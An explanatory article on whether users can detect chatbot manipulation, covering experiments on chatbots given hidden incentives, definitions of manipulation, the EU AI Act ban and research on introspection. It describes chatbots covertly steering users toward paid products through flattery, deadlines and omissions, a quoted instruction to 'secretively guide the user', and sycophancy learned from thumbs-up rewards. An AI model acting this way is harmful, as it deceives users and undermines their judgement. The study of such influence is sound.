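# Perceived and actual manipulation by chatbots: how well people can tell when they are being influenced

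## Attempt, effect and perception

Manipulation by a chatbot means steering, or trying to steer, what users think or do in ways that bypass their judgement or serve an aim they do not know about. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation ends and ordinary persuasion begins. Users' impressions are an uncertain guide to whether it has occurred, because some people feel manipulated although their beliefs have not changed, and others change their minds without noticing any pressure. This matters because chatbot companies rely in part on users' ratings and complaints to detect problems.

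In an invented conversation, Dana, who has been feeling low, asks a chatbot whether mental health apps help. She does not know that the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on paid apps and has instructed it to promote them. The chatbot replies that apps can help a lot. When Dana mentions that she already does a free breathing exercise, the chatbot calls that a fine start but says that people who are serious about feeling better usually move on to a full programme. It then names a paid one with a discount that ends on Sunday. Dana says thanks and closes the window.

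The set-up is close to a real experiment. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk with a chatbot about everyday questions, including Dana's. If the chatbot had a hidden aim when discussing that question, the aim was commercial. Before and after talking, participants rated from 0 to 100 on a slider how far they believed a related statement, in this case that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

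Three questions about Dana's evening need different evidence: whether the chatbot tried to manipulate her, whether the conversation changed her belief, and whether she noticed. Anyone who can read the company's instructions and the transcript can judge whether the chatbot tried. Neither document shows what happened to her belief, and only Dana can report what she noticed.

A *manipulation attempt* here means a chatbot's use of manipulative means, or its pursuit of an undisclosed aim, whether or not it works. Calling this an attempt does not imply that a program can want anything. A *hidden incentive* is an undisclosed aim of this kind, and it need not be bad. Shen and colleagues gave some versions of their chatbot a benevolent aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, but kept it secret and supplied the same list of tactics. These versions' behavior also counts as a manipulation attempt,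 even if many users would forgive it.

*Perceived manipulation* is the user's judgement that the chatbot was trying to steer them by unfair or hidden means. This is separate from whether users realise that their own opinion has changed. Dana could easily spot the sales pitch but miss that it worked. Shen and colleagues used a questionnaire in which participants rated how manipulative the chatbot had been and, in a separate question, described whether their view had shifted and why.

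| Combination | Attempt? | Belief moved by the conversation? | Manipulation perceived? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dana thinks "this is a sales pitch", yet ends up more convinced that paid apps are better. |
| Unnoticed and effective | Yes | Yes | No | Dana comes away believing in paid apps and remembers a helpful chat. |
| Noticed and ineffective | Yes | No | Yes | The Sunday deadline annoys Dana, and her opinion stays where it was. |
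| Suspected but never attempted | No | No | Yes | A neutral chatbot lists prices because Dana asked for them, and she assumes it earns a commission. |
| Moved by honest argument | No | Yes | No | A neutral chatbot describes the trials of such apps, and Dana revises her opinion. |

The table omits some of the eight combinations that three yes-or-no questions allow. One of these is an attempt that fails without anyone noticing it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who never identifies the manipulation but still rejects the chatbot's framing. The fourth row shows *unfounded suspicion*, which is perceived manipulation where there was no attempt. A user who suspects a chatbot that tried and failed is different, because that user is right that the chatbot tried.

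Users' remarks during a conversation seldom show which row they belong in. One participant in the experiment by Smith and colleagues asked the chatbot, "could you stop pushing the paid apps". The participant had plainly noticed the pushing, but the remark does not show whether their opinion of paid apps had already changed.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot built to shift people's moral judgements with a control chatbot. The first chatbot changed participants' moral ratings, but they found it no more convincing or likeable than the control. The researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the influence. That is plausible, but rating how convincing a chatbot seemed is different from judging whether it was trying to steer you.

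### How a chatbot comes to steer

Dana's chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The model learns what is likely from a very large amount of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

The company would normally put its sales instruction in the *system prompt*, a standing text that sets the model's role, limits and behaviour before the user types anything. The end user usually cannot see it, according to *Prompt and system prompt*, a definition from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet. A few sentences there are enough to make a chatbot sell to users instead of advising them. Shen and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to "secretively guide the user toward your hidden incentive" and another to give balanced pros and cons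 and let the user decide. Both versions used GPT-4o, and nothing in the chat window showed participants which one they had.

Training can also produce steering without any such instruction. Many chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The developer can convert these marks into a *reward signal*, a score that training tries to increase, so the chatbot gives more of the kinds of replies people liked. But a reply can earn a thumbs up for being useful or merely for being pleasant, and the score is the same. OpenAI had this kind of problem with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it later withdrew. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have increased the model's *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with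 and validate users even when they are wrong. In a passage that appears in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company added that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

### The belief effect

Suppose Dana rates the statement about paid apps at 40 before the conversation and at 55 afterwards. The difference of 15 points is her *belief shift*. It is tempting to credit the chatbot with all of it, but she might have drifted upward anyway, perhaps because the first questionnaire set her thinking. What the chatbot contributed is the *belief effect*:

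> belief effect = B(with conversation) − B(without conversation)

B is Dana's rating at the same moment in two versions of the same evening. If she would have said 45 after an hour of television, the effect is 55 − 45 = 10 points. The shift can also understate the effect. Suppose she starts and ends at 60 on an evening when reading her bank statement would otherwise have brought her down to 45. Her shift is zero, but the belief effect is 15 points.

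Only one of Dana's two evenings, with the conversation or without it, can happen. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Some objects allow a way around it. Holland's example is a light switch, which one can flick off and on again while assuming that the room has stayed the same in between. This doesn't work for Dana, because she would remember the conversation on a later evening without it, and it could still affect her.

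So Dana cannot observe her own belief effect either. She may remember saying 40 and see that she now says 55, but she can only guess at the 45.

### Random assignment, with a worked example

Holland's statistical solution estimates the average effect across people instead of the effect on one person. Some people have the conversation and others do not, and the difference between the two groups' average beliefs estimates the average effect. This works only if the groups are alike to begin with. If participants could choose, people who already like apps might be more likely to pick the chatbot that praises apps. Researchers therefore assign participants at random, which balances income, mood, prior opinions and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Any imbalance left by chance tends to shrink as the groups grow.

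In a hypothetical study, 300 people are split into three groups of 100. One group talks with Dana's selling chatbot, another with a neutral chatbot, and the third does a crossword for the same length of time.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chatbot | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Neutral chatbot | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Crossword, no conversation | 40 | 42 | +2 |

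The crossword group provides an estimate of what participants would believe without a conversation. The estimated average effect of talking with the selling chatbot on belief is therefore 54 − 42 = 12 points, two fewer than the raw shift. Talking with the neutral chatbot has an effect of 46 − 42 = 4 points. The selling instruction added the remaining 54 − 46 = 8 points.

None of these numbers measures the effect on Dana. An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that most people stayed put while a minority moved 50. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Shen and colleagues' data, the median shift was close to zero, but ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points regardless of direction. That average covers all their conditions, including neutral chatbots, so it is little evidence of how much the hidden incentives moved people's ratings.

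Holland insisted that an effect is always relative to some stated alternative, so the comparison group deserves as much attention as the size of the difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either to a chatbot with a covert goal or to a set of information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the results show how much more or less the chatbot influenced people than slanted reading material did. The cards worked unusually well on health questions, which may be part of the reason the chatbot looked weaker there than on finance or public policy.

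Smith and colleagues compared two groups that used the same manipulative chatbot, one of which also saw warnings that exposed its tactics. People without the warnings shifted an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, while people with them shifted 3.3 points. The 12-point difference is the effect of the warnings. The study had no group that used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot, so it can't show how much of the 15.3-point shift the manipulation caused.

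The comparison also requires the assumption of no interference (*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, 2016), which means that a person's outcome must not depend on which group other people were assigned to. If Dana's sister were in the crossword group and Dana called her to recommend the app, the comparison would understate the chatbot's effect.

### Standard deviation and Cohen's d

Twelve points on a slider may be a lot or a little, depending on how much people's answers differ anyway. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures this spread as, roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. If the average is 54, the SD is 20 and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 34 and 74.

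*Cohen's d* expresses the gap between two groups in these units:

> d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ SD pooled across both groups

In the invented study, the mean rating was 12 points higher in the selling chatbot group than in the crossword group. Every group had an SD of 20, so d is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. This means a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would give a higher rating than one from the crossword group about 66 times in 100. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare a study that used a 0–100 slider with one that used a seven-point scale.

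Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels for Cohen's d, which are small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8, but warns that they are arbitrary. For example, a programme that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter even with a d of only 0.1. A small average effect likewise matters more when a chatbot talks with millions of people.

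The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives a d of 0.50, which is the 12-point difference between the groups' average shifts divided by the pooled SD of the shifts. The SD was 25.0 points in the group without warnings and 22.6 in the group with them. The worked example divides by the SD of the final ratings instead, so the two values of d are not directly comparable. In the group without warnings, the SD was larger than the average shift of 15.3 points, which suggests that many people barely moved or moved away from the chatbot's goal.

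### Belief change alone is not manipulation

In the worked example, a neutral chatbot moved people by 4 points without manipulating them. A chatbot with nothing to sell might have told Dana about *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 2,821 participants. People who used the apps had fewer depressive symptoms afterward than the control groups, by 0.46 SD. If Dana thinks better of apps after hearing this, she has responded to evidence. But this evidence gives her no reason to pay for one, because the pooled comparison is between apps and control groups, not between paid and free apps. The selling chatbot could quote the figure accurately and still use it to mislead her.

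Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's capacity to reason. They named their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of both. The size of a change in belief therefore cannot show which kind of influence produced it.

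They measured attempts separately, by counting the replies that contained manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the chatbot was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs about public policy to a similar degree. Shen and colleagues also found little connection between manipulative language and its effect. They ran four existing methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language on their 1,035 conversations, and the scores bore almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved. The one exception was a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

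## What makes influence manipulative, and whether it can be noticed

The company behind Dana's chatbot kept its commission secret, and the chatbot praised her, hinted that serious people pay, and mentioned a deadline. Most people would probably call this manipulative. Philosophers disagree about which part makes it manipulative, and their answers affect how much a user could notice even in principle. If manipulation is hidden by definition, a person who complains that a chatbot is manipulating them must be mistaken, because influence they have noticed no longer counts as manipulation.

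### Three definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Their main worry is autonomy, because people can weigh, discount or resist an influence when making a decision only if they know about it. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons openly. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the victim knows that this is happening.

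On this account, someone can manipulate people for their own good. Suppose Dana wants to sleep better, and her sister secretly asks three friends to mention to Dana how well they have slept since giving up late-night television. If Dana then gives it up too, her sister has manipulated her.

An influence can be open even if its target couldn't explain how it works psychologically. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work partly through disgust, and few smokers could describe the mechanism, but they correctly assume who put the warnings there and why. The account also requires someone to intend to hide the influence, so a grey sky that lowers Dana's mood does not manipulate her. The hiding must also succeed. Klenk (2021) points out in *(Online) manipulation* that, on this view, a schemer whose target sees through the scheme has only tried to manipulate.

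In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) instead describes a manipulator as someone who moves people's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. A lie violates the ideal of true belief. A red herring can be true and still manipulative, because it draws attention to something irrelevant. The discount in Dana's conversation may really end on Sunday, but that has no bearing on whether paid apps work better than free exercises.

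The ideals that count are the ones the influencer believes in. Noggle argues that just as people who say something false but believe it have not lied, people who stir up an emotion they think is fitting have not manipulated anyone, even if they are wrong. He accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes the pitch is not acting manipulatively. The managers of Dana's company might therefore not be manipulative if they honestly thought paid apps were better. They would be manipulative if they left out the commission while thinking it relevant to her decision, since Noggle also counts deliberate omissions, such as a charity not mentioning its overheads.

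This makes manipulation hard for users to recognize. To know whether someone has manipulated her, Dana would have to know what that person considered true, relevant and appropriate for her. Noggle concludes that we can seldom tell whether a stranger has manipulated us, and that it is more practical to teach people to examine their own intentions than to blame others for theirs.

Klenk's definition requires less of the manipulator. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. The manipulator must want a result but needn't intend to hide anything, deceive anyone or do harm. In Klenk's example, a reminder from a meditation app is not manipulative if the designers chose it to show users why meditating is worthwhile, but it is manipulative if they would have sent it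 regardless, because it keeps people using the app. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators put in a lot of effort.

The definition covers much of ordinary life, including much selling and some parenting. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. So a user learns little about whether to worry from hearing that a chatbot is manipulative in this sense.

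### Does noticing manipulation end it?

The hidden-influence definition seems to support a short argument:

Manipulation is hidden influence. Influence that the target notices is not hidden, so manipulation stops as soon as the target notices it.

Klenk objects to the conclusion that manipulation must go unnoticed, because whether a salesman manipulates should depend on what he does. If he plays on the pride of two car buyers and only one of them notices, that view implies he manipulated only the other. Klenk adds that it encourages people to blame victims for not paying attention, and governments to educate the public when they should restrain manipulators.

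Distinguishing attempted from successful manipulation resolves the salesman example, since he tried to manipulate both buyers and succeeded with one. The point about blame is weaker than it looks, because a householder who could have locked the door is still not responsible for the burglary. Klenk recognises that defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid these problems, but notes that Susser and colleagues reject that definition. The amended argument would still imply that an attempt fails once the target notices it, and some cases suggest otherwise.

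Klenk borrows an example of an obvious guilt trip from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike doesn't have to hide anything, and Janice may know exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if Janice could not resist, Mike coerced her, and if she could resist and didn't, she chose to act on a bad reason and the choice was still hers. Neither description fits very well. Mike threatened nothing, and going to New York remained an acceptable option. Janice might also think her guilt is absurd and no reason to cancel, but cancel anyway to be rid of the feeling.

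The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a newer theory of Noggle's, on which manipulation works by inducing mistakes. The theory covers pressure because giving in to it against one's own better judgement is a mistake, just as adopting a false belief is. Other philosophers discussed in the entry treat non-coercive pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, as manipulation in its own right.

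Noggle agrees that manipulation can succeed even when people know that someone is playing on their emotions. But his original account surprisingly implies that Mike, the father in Barnhill's story, doesn't manipulate Janice. Mike thinks that she *ought* to feel guilty, so by his own standard he isn't leading her astray. He would be manipulating her if he thought the guilt undeserved and used it anyway. Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator either way, though one could argue that Mike's fear as a parent is itself a reason he is showing her.

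This dispute is partly about what the word "manipulation" means. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence can keep that definition by calling the guilt trip something else. Changing the label doesn't change the fact that Janice noticed the influence and still gave in to it.

Suppose Dana knows that the chatbot praises everyone. When it calls her breathing exercise a fine start, she thinks "it would say that to anybody", but the praise still pleases her, and the pleasure makes the next recommendation sound a little better. She has noticed the flattery and its insincerity but not its effect on her, and she may feel safe because she recognized the flattery. Experiments are needed to show how often people react like this, and later sections discuss them. But the case is possible, and it exposes an ambiguity in the argument's second step, which does not hold as it stands because people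 can notice influence in one respect and miss it in another. A defender of the hidden-influence account can say that the flattery still manipulates Dana because part of it is hidden, but that means noticing the manipulation has not ended it.

One of Noggle's examples is a car advertisement that contains no lies but suggests that the car will make its owner young, vigorous and attractive. Every viewer knows that the company wants to sell cars, but few may notice how the association between the car and the people in the picture affects them. Some philosophers, including Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield according to the encyclopedia, think that manipulators hide their intentions. They would have trouble calling this advertisement manipulative, because the wish to sell is plain. Philosophers who think that manipulators hide their technique could easily call it manipulative.

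Klenk offers a harder case for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, is about to turn 30 and starts seeing advertisements for baby products, though she had no plans for children. She knows why the advertisements appear and how the targeting works, and she tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. If that is manipulation, then manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A defender of the view could answer that Zaire understands the targeting without understanding how the pictures affect her, but then almost any influence on a human mind would count as hidden.

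The argument therefore can't be used to judge users' complaints. It holds only if "notices" means noticing everything that matters about an influence, which people rarely do. Even then, it depends on a definition of manipulation that excludes open guilt trips.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. In their experiment, warnings revealed that objective, but people who saw them still moved slightly toward the chatbot's goal on average. The study could not establish whether the chatbot's tactics caused this remaining shift. If they did, the definition would not count that influence as manipulation, because the objective was no longer hidden.

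### Hidden aims, means and effects

These cases differ because three things can be hidden. Dana may not know the recommendation's *purpose*, which is to earn a commission. She may know that but miss the *means*, such as the way the remark about serious people makes her free exercise look half-hearted. Or she may recognise both but miss the *effect*, not realising that her own opinion has changed.

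Shen and colleagues say that what is hidden is mainly the aim. Their classification of manipulation separates a chatbot's stated purpose, such as helping, from an undisclosed one, such as selling. They treat it as a matter of degree. They also list exploiting vulnerabilities and tailoring the message to the person, but do not require every feature to be present. In an interview by Smith and colleagues for an early version of their warnings, a participant was aware of an aim but not of the means, and felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

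Of the three, the means are the easiest for a user to report in a way others can check. Dana can copy out the sentence about the deadline, and anyone can read it. Omissions are harder to report. If the chatbot never mentioned a free app that works equally well, Dana has no sentence to point to, and she would need to know about the app already to notice the omission.

A user can only infer a chatbot's hidden aim, perhaps because the chatbot keeps bringing up paid apps. Her suspicion may be reasonable, but it depends partly on what she believes about chatbots and their intentions, and an honest chatbot that rated paid apps as better would also keep bringing them up. Confirming the suspicion requires the company's instructions to the chatbot or records of the company's commercial deals.

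The effect on belief is the hardest part to notice. Dana can report that her opinion changed and what she thinks changed it, but she can't observe the effect itself, however good her memory is.

The complaint "this chatbot manipulated me" usually contains claims about all three. Dana could be right about the deadline, wrong about the commission, and unable to know how either affected her opinion. In a later paper cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less in applied ethics than finding the specific feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is a problem. This is good advice for anyone reading users' complaints.

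### Can a chatbot manipulate without intentions?

On both Susser and colleagues' account and Noggle's, manipulation requires someone who intends something. In Dana's case, that can be the people who wrote the sales instruction, with the chatbot as their tool. They chose the aim, but not necessarily the means. In earlier experiments that Smith and colleagues review, models told only to be persuasive came up with flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. So it is quite possible that nobody at Dana's company thought of hinting that serious people pay.

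Training can also produce the aim without anyone planning it. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 may be an example. If nobody planned its flattery and the model itself has no intentions, the flattery is not manipulation on an intention-based account, even if it influences a user as much as a con artist's would.

Noggle insisted on intention because a rule against manipulation makes sense only if the people it addresses can tell when they are breaking it. This suggests that a rule for chatbots should address their developers. They may not know what a chatbot will say in a particular reply, but they can test what kinds of replies their training rewards.

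This suggests judging the training incentive instead of a state of mind. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post by Klenk, requires only that the influence be non-accidental, not that it be intended, so recommender systems and generative AI can qualify. Flattery that training has rewarded thousands of times is non-accidental. A companion post, Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, warns of "unwitting manipulation" by generative AI on behalf of people with no bad intentions.

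Klenk's question about the meditation app also applies to a reward signal. When the reply that helps a user reason differs from the reply that merely pleases, which one does the training favour? A score based only on thumbs-up marks does not measure whether a reply helps the user reason, so training on it tends to favour the pleasing reply. That does not make every reply manipulative, because users often like a reply for being helpful. Researchers can study this tendency without settling whether a model wants anything.

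In the 2021 paper, Klenk went further and suggested that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines could not even grasp causes, let alone aim to reveal reasons. Today's chatbots explain causes and set out arguments in detail, so this is no longer a good reason to accept the claim. It is still unclear whether a given system produces its arguments because they inform people or because they get results.

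Manipulation can also be defined by its outcome, without reference to the influencer's state of mind or incentives. Barnhill's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, comes close to this. It counts influence as manipulative if it makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or probably against their interests. Researchers could test part of this by randomly assigning people to chatbots and checking whose beliefs end up further from the evidence. But a definition based only on outcomes would exclude failed attempts, and would count an honest mistake as manipulation if it did enough damage.

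The table applies the accounts to four versions of Dana's chatbot. In each version, the influence works and Dana does not notice it. The training-incentive column uses Klenk's idea of indifference but does not require anyone to have an aim.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle, 1996) | Training or design incentive (after Klenk) | Outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
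| The company secretly tells the chatbot to sell paid apps, whether or not they help. | Yes | Yes, if the managers think they are misleading Dana or withholding something relevant | Yes | Only if Dana's beliefs or choices get worse |
| The designers secretly tell the chatbot to encourage healthy coping. | Yes | No, if they think every tactic leaves her with truer beliefs and fitting emotions | Depends on whether they chose the tactics to show her reasons | No, if she ends up better informed |
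| The chatbot flatters her because training rewarded approval; nobody planned it. | No, because nobody intended to hide anything | No | Yes, if the reward ignored whether replies gave users reasons | Only if her beliefs or choices get worse |
| The chatbot repeats an error from a source that it has good grounds to trust. | No | No | No, if its training rewarded accuracy | Yes, if the error harms her |

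The broad notion of a manipulation attempt introduced earlier covers every case here except the honest error. This breadth makes it useful for sorting experiments, which often can't establish anyone's state of mind, but a chatbot can make an attempt in this sense without wronging anyone.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers addressed the same questions in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which bans certain manipulative systems. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur (Germany's network regulator), the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. The Commission says the guidelines are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice.

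The EU ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. All of these conditions must be met, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

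The EU AI Act is broader than the hidden-influence account because only subliminal techniques have to be beyond a person's consciousness. The law firm Wiggin cites the guidelines' example of images too well hidden for people to perceive consciously, which the brain may still process. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the words "manipulative" and "deceptive". That analysis still describes the target as manipulation that happens without the individual noticing. But Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the law may still protect a user who noticed the manipulation.

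Whether the ban requires *intention* is less clear. The phrase "the objective, or the effect" allows a case to succeed without proof of a plan, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban can apply when nobody intended to manipulate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also lists objective and effect as alternatives. But the text also contains the word "purposefully". The law firm Freshfields reports that the guidelines take this to mean techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence, alter or control behaviour, and that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. Flattery that a chatbot learned from users' thumbs-up ratings could be hard to classify, because a developer might call it incidental and a regulator might answer that the training rewarded it.

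The *harm* requirement excludes far more cases than awareness or intention does. Dana bought nothing, and moving a few points on a slider is not a decision. Even if she had paid for the app, a small subscription would probably not count as significant harm, although consumer law might still forbid the hidden commission. Most of the experiments on chatbot influence measure beliefs about everyday questions, so their results could show manipulation in every philosophical sense discussed here without showing a breach of Article 5(1)(a). To prove a breach, a regulator would need evidence of what people would have decided without the chatbot, and a single user's complaint cannot provide that.

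## Why people misjudge what changed their minds

If someone asked Dana, a minute after she closed the chat window, why she now thinks better of paid apps, she might say that a structured programme sounded sensible, or that she had been meaning to take her low mood more seriously. People answer such questions easily, but psychologists have been collecting evidence since the 1970s that the answers are often wrong. People overlook things that influenced them and credit or blame things that made no difference.

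### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

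Another of their studies found the opposite error. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the emotional impact.

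Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused a judgement, they consider whether the suggested cause is the kind of thing that would produce such a judgement, rather than recalling how they reached it. The knit of a stocking seems a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table does not. The answer feels like introspection but comes from a general theory about people, which may happen to be right.

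Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file, rate her on four qualities, and say how five details in the file had affected each rating. The researchers had varied these details, which included whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. For intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so those reports were close to worthless. Other participants, who guessed how such details would affect them without seeing the file, were about as accurate on every quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, Dana's statement that the Sunday deadline swayed her may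 be no more reliable than a stranger's guess after reading the transcript.

The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People can also be right about one cause while missing another. In a third study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked, for example, to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the share who gave a related answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. A student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been telling the truth, since the word pair might have had no effect if the student's mother had used another brand.

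When the researchers asked those students directly whether the word pairs had influenced them, the number who said yes ranged from zero to more than twice the number who probably had been, depending on the word. A count of people who feel influenced can therefore be far too low or far too high.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that much of the trouble came from the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks promptly and specifically. If the question comes late, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In one experiment they cite, people stated the rule they were following as they sorted cards. Where they put the card differed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

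Ericsson and Simon object in particular to a question from an experiment on electric shocks. The interviewer told participants that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. Participants could not remember the answer, because they had not compared themselves with people in another group.

The reply holds for many reports, but not for the one that matters most here, which is Dana's report of how the chatbot affected her belief. She may accurately remember thinking about the discount, but she has no memory of the same evening without the chatbot to compare it with. Both sides would therefore expect her to fail to judge the effect accurately.

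The strongest recent evidence that introspection can be accurate comes from studies of choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task, people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but accuracy remained high when they were excluded. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson had set. *Invisible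 Gorillas in the Mind* cautions that inference is still difficult to rule out completely as the source of accurate reports.

These participants saw a list of attributes and later answered questions about exactly those attributes, whereas a chatbot's reply comes with no such list. Dana could probably say how much the price mattered to her, but she would be more likely to overlook the effect of the warm tone and the missing free app, as people did with the position of the stockings.

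### Forgetting the earlier opinion

Someone who does not realise her opinion has changed has no reason to look for a cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays moved towards the position they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked them what attitude they had reported a week earlier, on the first questionnaire, they gave their new attitude instead. People in the control group remembered correctly.

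Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same thing with a more ordinary kind of persuasion. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools for racial integration. One to two weeks later, three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answer and warned that they would check it. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered opposing it, and more firmly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

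*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* later tested the essay method used by Bem and McConnell on a large scale. Writing such an essay shifted attitudes, but students who had a choice about it changed no more than students who had none, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. This undermines the usual account of why attitudes change in these experiments. The replication did not repeat Bem and McConnell's memory test, and the busing study does not depend on the essay method.

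Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested how well people remember their earlier beliefs after reading a persuasive text. Students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children rated their belief on a nine-point scale at the start of a semester. Six to eleven weeks later, they read a one-sided article, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. In the table, 1 is the most extreme version of a student's original view, and higher numbers mean a weaker version or a move to the opposite view.

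| Experiment and article | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 students), article agreed with them | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 1, article disagreed with them | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 2 (117 students), article agreed with them | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| 2, article disagreed with them | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

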